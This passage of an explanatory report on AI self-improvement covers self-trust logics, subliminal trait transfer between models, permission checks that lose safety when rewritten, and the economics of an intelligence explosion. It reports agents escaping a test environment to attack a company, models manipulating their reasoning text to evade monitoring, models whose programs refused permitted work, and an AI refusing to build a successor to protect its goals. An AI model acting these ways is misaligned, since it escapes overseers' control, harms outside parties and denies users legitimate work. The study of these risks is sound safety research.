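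*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and it constructs two logics that avoid this. However, an agent that reasons consistently about its own beliefs could still be wrong about a successor.

All these agents face a further difficulty, which Soares and Fallenstein call the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. If Parent could predict everything Child would do, Parent would already be as smart as Child. Parent therefore has to judge Child's design without knowing what Child will do. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for good moves and had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

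The usual theory of rational choice doesn't capture this kind of judgement, according to a report by Fallenstein and Soares. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised it in *New report* (2015). They considered formal proof the best available model of such judgement, but doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help, since many of the same obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

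*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a probabilistic method that avoids the paradoxes. The reasoner gives each mathematical statement a probability, which serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It adjusts these prices as a slow process proves more theorems. The main requirement is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

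Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of some easily recognised kind at 50 cents, although 90% of them turn out to be true. A trader who bought one share in each would gain an average of 40 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit. A reasoner that meets the requirement must therefore eventually raise its prices.

Such a reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more now. Parent needed this kind of trust, but here it involves probabilities rather than certainty.

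Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is too inefficient to use, doesn't make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. The last drawback is serious for self-modification, because an AI could make an irreversible mistake long before its beliefs became reliable. The method addresses a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, but a successor may be a different system. Abram Demski's profile on the site of MATS, a training programme, describes work on this gap. The work models human progress and AI progress as two such reasoners to study when one should trust the other.

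*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses reasoners that make estimates and revise them in response to new arguments. The paper suggests that such reasoners could plausibly trust themselves, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to conclusions that remain open to revision.

Critics of this research point out that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without formal proofs. An AI could probably do the same for a single rewrite, so Löb's theorem does not make self-improvement impossible. But small risks add up, and ordinary judgement is far too unreliable to get an AI through a billion rewrites without a serious mistake. Rice's theorem also applies to the rewritten program, so no algorithm could decide for every system whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The AI would therefore have to restrict itself to rewrites it could check.

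### Networks have no written goal to copy

Whatever goals a trained network has are spread across its weights rather than written in a line of code, and researchers can only partly read those weights. Copying the weights exactly preserves the network's behaviour but doesn't improve it. Training the copy further may change its goals, and a successor with a new architecture usually can't use the old weights.

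Developers can write a document describing how they want a model to behave and use it to produce training examples and scores. An AI could do the same for its successor. But the successor learns from the examples and scores, and may end up with some other goal that happens to fit them.

Training data can also pass on traits that nobody can see in it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this with the following experiment:

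1. They instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists.
4. They asked this "student" to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

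Harmful traits can spread in the same way. The researchers also used a larger model that other training had made generally malicious. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a student on the rest. The student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for the control students.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose both weights start at 0, and training the teacher to prefer owls changes them to 3 and 1. The preference depends only on the first weight, but the numbers the teacher writes depend on the sum of both weights, which is now 4. A student that also starts from 0 and 0 and learns to match that sum will raise both weights equally, to 2 and 2. Its first weight is now two-thirds of the teacher's, so it has learned two-thirds of the preference from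 data unrelated to owls.

This depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, or very similar ones. In a differently trained network, the weights that affect the numbers would have no particular connection to owls. When Cloud and colleagues used unrelated models, the student usually did not pick up the trait. A successor with a new architecture should therefore be much less susceptible, though it could still learn bad habits from what the data openly contains, and harmful data can pass safety screening.

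The same effect might help preserve good traits in a line of closely related models, but it would be a poor way to guarantee them because the AI could not choose which traits to pass on.

### Safe programs that became unsafe

An AI can lose a safety property even if the model doing the rewriting never changes. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that control what an agent may do, for example by checking whether a user has given consent. Every program was correct at the start, and the models' task was to make it more efficient or easier to maintain.

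In one example, the original program checks whether an agent has permission before every protected action. A more efficient program stores the result and checks again only when the version number of the agent's access token changes. It passes all the tests. The service later lets people delegate permissions. If someone withdraws a permission further up the chain of delegation, the token's version number stays the same, so the more efficient program keeps acting without permission. The original still works because it checks every time.

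The researchers introduced changes like this after four rounds of rewriting. By then, 22 of 24 programs from GPT-5.6 Sol had come to depend on the old conditions, so the changes made them unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the original programs stayed correct.

Whether an unsafe program stayed in use depended on how the system chose programs. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 more searches using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar open-source system, which keep old programs and their scores in an archive. After the change in permissions, some searches kept using the old scores and others retested the archived programs. The table shows the programs selected after 60 edits.

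| Scores | Unsafe on the main tests | Fully correct on the main tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Updated | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

With the old scores, the same 22 unsafe programs still ranked highest after 100 edits, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. Updating the scores fixed this immediately. The three remaining failures on independent tests show that the main tests had gaps.

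A program can keep running after tests find a fault in it. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. A rule that kept the current program when nothing passed left the unsafe program running every time. Going back to the original program restored safety every time, provided the original still met the current requirements.

The original was also a better starting point for repairs. Three models tried to repair the same 42 unsafe programs over six rounds. Fourteen programs remained unsafe when the models edited the current version, compared with only one when they edited the original. The benefit varied between models, and stronger models repaired most of the programs from either version.

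Systems could remain safe and keep the improvements. In the largest experiment, systems that tested every candidate fully, or returned to an earlier program that still passed, ended with correct programs that used over 43% fewer resources to run. This figure excludes the resources used for testing, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only briefly.

These were small programs, and people had supplied the tests and clear rules about permission. The models that did the editing stayed the same throughout, so the experiments don't show whether a model's own goals would survive changes to the model. They do show that a self-improving system needs to retest old parts when its environment changes and have something safe to run while it makes repairs.

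### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

In 2024, the legal scholar Peter Salib argued that many AI systems able to improve themselves would choose not to. An AI might find it as hard as people do to align a successor, which means making it reliably pursue the intended goals. A more capable successor with different goals could then threaten its maker, just as a superintelligence could threaten humanity. Omohundro also starts from an AI's concern for its present goals, but in his talk he predicts that AI systems will find ways around any barrier to improving themselves, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

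Which of them is right depends partly on how bad a failure would be. Suppose an AI can achieve 1 unit of its goal without a successor, and 10 with one that shares the goal. The table shows how confident the AI would have to be that a successor would share its goal before building one.

| Situation | No successor | Shares the goal | Has other goals | Builds if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
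| Failure achieves nothing | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Failure is disastrous | 1 | 10 | −100 | 92% |
| Failure is disastrous, but a rival may build one anyway | −50 | 10 | −100 | 45% |

The bottom row shows that caution is worth much less if a rival's system would probably take over anyway. Many human developers of AI are already in this position. They accept Salib's premise that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous, but they keep building more capable systems, partly because others would if they stopped.

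An AI might also avoid the choice by making small changes to itself one at a time, testing each and undoing any that seemed to shift its goals. This would be safer than training an unfamiliar successor, but small shifts could still add up. If every version accepts a successor that values careful testing 1% less than it does, the hundredth successor will value it 63% less than the original did. An AI could reduce this risk by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the one before.

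An AI might also not care whether its successor shares its goals. Salib's argument applies to systems with goals of their own that extend beyond the current task. A model whose only goal is to complete its assignments would build a successor if assigned to. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and it helps develop later Claude models. This doesn't refute Salib, because people still decide what to train, and today's models may not see their successors as a threat. But it means developers can't count on an AI to refuse to build its successor. An AI that did refuse might be protecting goals that people would want to correct.

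### Would AI solve alignment for its successors?

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it still does not know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It is nevertheless trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could also do alignment research and so help solve the problem.

Anthropic says that models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they find none. It says the rare misalignment in present models might also compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It adds that people might be unable to build the tools needed to tell which of these is happening.

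The outcome depends on how much of each fault a successor inherits. Suppose the first model misbehaves in 0.1% of its tasks. Each successor starts with *r* times its predecessor's rate and adds 0.1 percentage points of its own.

| Value of *r* | What it means | Rate in the tenth model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Each model removes half of the inherited faults | 0.2% |
| 1 | Faults pass on unchanged | 1.0% |
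| 1.5 | Inherited faults grow by half | 11.3% |

*r* could stay below 1 if better models are also better at finding and removing faults in their successors, but it could rise above 1 if flawed models write flawed training data or approve one another's mistakes. OpenAI says that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

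Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers can't safely research how to remove that incentive. A capable AI with poor vision, by contrast, could safely help improve computer vision, because its poor vision would not give it a reason to sabotage the work. They still thought early systems could take over much of the safety research if people could trust it. People would therefore have to solve enough of the problem themselves to get a trustworthy first researcher.

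Checking that researcher is becoming harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that monitoring the reasoning models write out as they work is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate this text and sometimes complete complex tasks without it (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet he also thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence against other AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular.

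Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the affected research used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

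## When improvements compound and when they die out

People have less time to check each new system when its successor arrives sooner. Successors will come faster and faster only if each improvement shortens the wait for the next one, even as good ideas get harder to find.

### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky (2013) called this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. When a system uses thinking power to improve itself, what matters is how much more thinking power it gains. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942.

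In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. After 50 generations, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about five if *k* is 0.9 but multiply to about 117,000 if *k* is 1.1.

In Fermi's reactor, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared with a delay, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return. An AI that could improve itself by rewriting software would go through its rounds much faster than one that had to wait for new chip factories.

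Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", returns are so poor that reinvesting them adds almost nothing. For example, if 100 units of work yield ln(100) = 4.61 units of improvement, adding those to the original 100 raises the yield only to 4.65, and all later rounds together add less than 0.001. In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and growth is steady, as in the world economy. In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1. Yudkowsky argued that human history doesn't rule this out, because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. He thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to calculate *k*.

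The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed a similar idea as a ratio in his 2014 book on superintelligence. In the summary by the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve:

*dI/dt* = *O*/*R*.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) points out that how intelligence grows depends on how *O* and *R* change as the system improves. Suppose a system has an intelligence of 100 and puts all of it into improving itself, so that *O* = *I*. If *R* stays at 10, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 14,800 after 50 years. If *R* starts at 10 but rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains 10 units every year and reaches only 600 in the same time.

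Benthall also argues that an AI can't get much better at prediction by changing only itself. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and it has to collect new data from outside. These limits are real, but the argument doesn't show that AI systems are close to them. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which suggests that there was a lot of room for improvement.

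### The compounding condition

Bostrom gave no units for intelligence or recalcitrance, so nobody can measure his ratio. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using elasticities, which compare percentages. Their basic model has three quantities:

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency.
- *Ȧ* is the rate of discovery, meaning how much *A* rises in a year.
- *C* is the capability of the AI systems that developers can train.

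Three elasticities connect them:

- *d* is the direct effect of efficiency on discovery. If *A* rises by 1% and capability stays the same, *Ȧ* changes by *d*%. Past discoveries can provide tools for new ones, but they also use up the easy ideas.
- *u* is the effect of efficiency on capability. If *A* rises by 1%, *C* rises by *u*%.
- *v* is the effect of capability on discovery. If *C* rises by 1%, *Ȧ* rises by *v*%.

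A 1% rise in efficiency therefore changes the rate of discovery by *d*% directly and by another *u* × *v*% through better AI. The growth rate of efficiency is *Ȧ*/*A*. If *A* rises by 1%, this ratio rises only if *Ȧ* rises by more than 1%. Progress therefore accelerates, with human labour and compute fixed, if

*d* + *u* × *v* > 1.

If *E* stands for the left-hand side, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. The table shows two examples in which the first doubling takes a year, *d* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.5. They differ only in how much having better AI helps with discovery.

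| | Dies out: *v* = 0.6, *E* = 0.5 | Accelerates: *v* = 2.6, *E* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 3 months |
| Ten doublings in all | 75 years | 3.3 years |

In the first example, efficiency never stops rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero. In the second, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Real limits would end the growth before then.

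Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth. In the same calculation, an *E* of 1.05 would mean reaching infinity in 29 years instead of 41 months. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes a similar point about the whole economy, where growth could take decades to become dramatic if the economy is close to the threshold.

The elasticities can also change, so an acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with new architectures. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI can't speed up then limit the total gain. Some parts also have little room to improve, such as kernels that already run close to a chip's top speed.

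### A fully automated company that slows down

Fully automated AI research doesn't need human researchers, but *E* can still be below 1. Suppose an AI company replaces its 1,000 researchers with 100,000 AI researchers of equal ability. They duplicate some of one another's work, so the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of their number, and the company's research becomes ten times as fast.

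From then on, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With the square root, this loop contributes 0.5 to *E*. If *d* is 0.2, then *E* is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so the company's progress slows down even though it has no human researchers.

The initial jump could still transform the field. If efficiency had been tripling every year before the replacement, it would rise about 2,150-fold in the next 2.7 years. Growth would then fall back to its old pace, at which the same rise would have taken seven years.

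The size of such a burst therefore depends on more than whether progress accelerates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden model fully automated AI research with a fixed amount of compute. The model's main inputs are the initial speed-up, the returns to software research and the distance to the limits of software. In a post of the same title, Davidson draws on the model to guess that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

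### About 15% needed, about 9% observed

To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues split the effect of capability on discovery into two steps. If capability rises by 1%, research effort rises by *x*%. If research effort rises by 1%, discovery rises by *w*%. The condition becomes *d* + *w* × *x* × *u* > 1. Subtracting *d* and dividing by 1 − *d*, which is positive as long as *d* is below 1, gives

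*r* × *x* × *u* > 1, where *r* = *w*/(1 − *d*).

Here *r* is the return to research. If research effort keeps doubling, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort.

The paper estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, the staff of the leading companies, and the supply of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The paper estimates *u* from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a *u* of 6.5 on the paper's scale. The paper assumes that doubling efficiency adds as much.

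So *x* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The observed figure is lower, at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, for each point.

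This comparison is very rough. Staff members estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think their estimate is very likely too high. The estimate comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the gain is plausibly above twofold, and a twofold gain would work out to about 4% per point. The gain in people's productivity also overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research depends on compute too.

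The 9% is an average, and the effect of each point is probably growing. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10% in total, the last eight would have added about 17% each, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly efficiency grows. The table shows what each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

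| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9% would already meet the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth hasn't risen to match, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

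Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate *x* without surveys. Older data imply that one more point on the index is worth as much as 16–35% more copies of the same model. But AI labour is only part of research spending, so the effect on total effort is proportionally smaller. Companies don't publish the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI researchers, but it would have to be about half to reach the threshold even with the higher figure, and no share would be enough with the lower one.

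Two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration. Based on the data, current progress could be either below the threshold or just above it.

### Returns to software research

The return to research, *r*, matters most if AI does all the work. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and nothing else holds research back, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* for several fields. It measures software progress by how much less computation a program needs for the same result.

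| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.25 | |
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

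Most of the software estimates are above 1, but only the estimate for SAT solvers has its whole range above 1. The chess estimate has the best data, with hundreds of measurements of the program's strength and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. For each of the last four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single long-run rate of progress and measured effort by the number of published authors. Those results depend heavily on the statistical assumptions. Even for the US economy, with 66 years of data, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

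They also found a problem with dividing one growth rate by another, as Cunningham and colleagues do. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from a fuller statistical analysis. The shortcut works only if both growth rates have been steady for a long time. If it overstated the return for AI as much as it did for chess, the productivity gain needed per point would be about 45% instead of 15%.

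Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is more optimistic about returns. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, and concludes that fully automated research would probably accelerate. AI systems could then produce much better successors within months on the same chips. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, uses a return of 1.25, based on Erdil and colleagues' results, but a small change in the estimate can move it below 1.

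These results are compatible with ordinary technologies not accelerating. When AIs aren't doing the research, only the direct effect *d* counts, and it is well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips. More intelligent software matters because it adds a second feedback loop.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs both researchers and chips to run experiments on, and extra researchers help much less if they have to wait for the same chips. Economists call two inputs complements if a shortage of one makes the other much less useful, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other.

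Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this. With equal weights, research compute *K* and labour *L* produce a total effort of

((*K*^*ρ* + *L*^*ρ*)/2)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens if a company gets many more AI researchers but no more compute for experiments.

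| Researchers | Complements (*σ* = 0.5) | In between (*σ* = 1) | Substitutes (*σ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

If the inputs to research are complements, even infinitely many researchers would only double the research effort. The feedback loop through AI labour then fades, and progress can keep accelerating only if the direct effect *d* is above 1 on its own. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because research would then have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers.

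The estimate of *σ* comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and labour from 2014 to 2024. Wages rose and compute got much cheaper, so the companies used more compute per employee. The size of this shift implies a *σ* of 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second model counts experiments that are nearly as large as the company's biggest AI models. Computation got cheaper, but the AI models grew so much that each of these experiments got more expensive. The estimated *σ* is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

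The data can't settle which model is right. They contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the error could distort both results, especially the second.

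In response to the bottleneck argument, Forethought says that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This helps if researchers keep testing models of the same ability, but not if they have to test every idea at the scale of their largest model, because that model will use as much compute as before.

A better reason for doubt is that AI might learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a researcher who can predict a full-size result from a test one-thousandth the size can run a thousand times as many tests. This skill doesn't change their conditions if it stays fixed, but it could if it improves with each generation of AI. The searches for new architectures show how hard such prediction is today.

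Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI agents instead of researchers.

### Training compute, data and judgement

Anthropic writes that current trends point to an AI that can build its own successor "given enough compute". Better algorithms may help little without larger training runs, because many of the biggest past gains grew with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

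*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training compute and min means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 1,000 does nothing until the developer gets more compute.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for ideas that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have the same incentive, though nobody knows how many such ideas exist.

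Data could hold back progress in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering out bad text seems to help only once. But AI can produce more material for later training, such as programming tasks with automatic tests, and may get better at designing it. Data collection is much harder to speed up when the data come only from slow events, such as the long-term effects of a drug.

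Human judgement is a bottleneck as long as AI can do only part of the research, because extra agents produce more ideas than people can assess. The best evidence that this bottleneck is easing is that models' research taste has improved, although tests of taste usually give the model the problem and the scoring rule.

Adding more agents may also help less once the easy ideas run out. METR researchers tested this on NanoGPT, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Agents found speed-ups cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up. For now, running the same agents for longer is a poor substitute for using better agents.

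### Chips, power and money

If software alone can't keep progress accelerating, economic growth might help. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues' extended model adds the contributions of the software and economic loops. If the software loop contributes 0.6 and the economic loops contribute 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although neither would be enough alone.

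The economic loops are slower because companies have to build chip factories, power plants and data centres. These loops would act like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, which pushed *k* above 1 but kept the reaction slow. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies' revenue about threefold. Growth this fast can't last long without a much larger economy, since anything that triples every year is 81 times as large after four years.

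Investors have funded much of this growth in the hope of future revenue, which lets companies buy chips before AI has earned the money. If investors lost confidence, companies would have to slow down. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

A bottleneck can be temporary. World Commerce Review describes how AI workers become less valuable as their number grows if other tasks still need people. Automating those tasks quickly enough can offset this effect. Building a power plant takes longer to automate than writing code because it needs machines and materials as well as plans.

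### Better at AI research, or at everything

An AI could keep getting better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Only skill at AI research feeds back into discovery, so Cunningham and colleagues separate this narrow capability from the broad capability that makes AI useful elsewhere.

In the earlier accelerating example, the first four doublings of efficiency take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If these doublings raise the AI's score on a test of running a hospital by 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, the score rises by 0.67 points a month during the first doubling but only 0.24 during the fourth. Progress at running hospitals slows down even though efficiency is growing faster. If each gain were only 20% smaller than the last, progress on the test would speed up too. Broad capability accelerates only if the gains from each doubling shrink more slowly than the time each doubling takes.

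Narrow acceleration is more likely where computers can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, and less likely where good data are scarce. It could still have large effects, since software and mathematics matter to many industries, and it could spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system that discovers how to learn from very few examples while in use. Such a system could learn hospital work quickly, even if its developers had only wanted a higher benchmark score.

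### What carries over to a superintelligence

The compounding condition would apply to a superintelligence because it follows from arithmetic, but the numbers in it might be very different. The 9% figure describes people working with AI assistants, so it can't show how much research would speed up if an AI needed no people.

Estimates of the returns to research are based on human work, so they reflect both how hard the problems are and how well people solve them. Ideas would probably still get harder to find for a superintelligence, but it might find many that people would miss. Its copies could share results immediately and waste less effort than human teams, or they could waste more by all making the same mistakes.

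Estimates of substitution between compute and labour apply least well to a superintelligence, because they come from companies that employed people, and a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, and no data exist for systems far above the human level. The link between compute and capability is better measured, but only for existing models and on benchmarks where a superintelligence would probably get the highest possible score.

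The physical limits are the most likely to still apply to a superintelligence. It could design a better chip factory and plan its construction more efficiently, but it would still have to wait for the building, the machines and the electricity.

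## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Whether AI progress is close to self-sustaining acceleration depends partly on how much AI already speeds up research. Estimates published in 2026 range from less than twofold to twelvefold, partly because they measure different things.

### From code to capability

Suppose an AI writes 90% of a company's code. The table shows how this could have a much smaller effect on the company's progress.

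| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Output per researcher | 4 times as high |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 2 times as fast |
| Speed of overall capability growth | 1.5 times as fast |

In this example, AI makes coding 16 times as fast, and coding used to take 80% of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, each researcher gets 1/(0.2 + 0.8/16) = 4 times as much done. If coding had taken only half their time, the gain would be less than twofold. If people needed as long to check the AI's code as they once needed to write it, there would be no gain, even though AI would still write 90% of the code.

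Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and a company has four times the labour but no extra compute, algorithmic progress speeds up only twofold (the square root of 4).

Models also get better because developers train them with more compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and training compute each triple every year, which together has the same effect as using nine times as much compute. If algorithmic progress becomes twice as fast while compute keeps tripling, efficiency rises ninefold a year and the combined effect is 27-fold. That is three triplings a year instead of two, so capability grows 1.5 times as fast.

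### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. It counts only projects they would have worked on anyway, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

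*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a strict test for claims that AI multiplies productivity. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the company would be just as happy to have no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic would value the two equally.

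The eightfold rise in code still suggests a substantial gain. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. Kwa (2026) tried several models of how coding and other work combine, and researchers' output more than doubled in all of them. These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one reader objected that although faster coding lets developers test more product ideas, they find good ones about as often as before.

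OpenAI measures how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the August figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work. The total counts all running time equally, whether an agent solves a problem or reaches a dead end.

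OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI with six phases:

1. Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests and hardware.
5. Analyse the results.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

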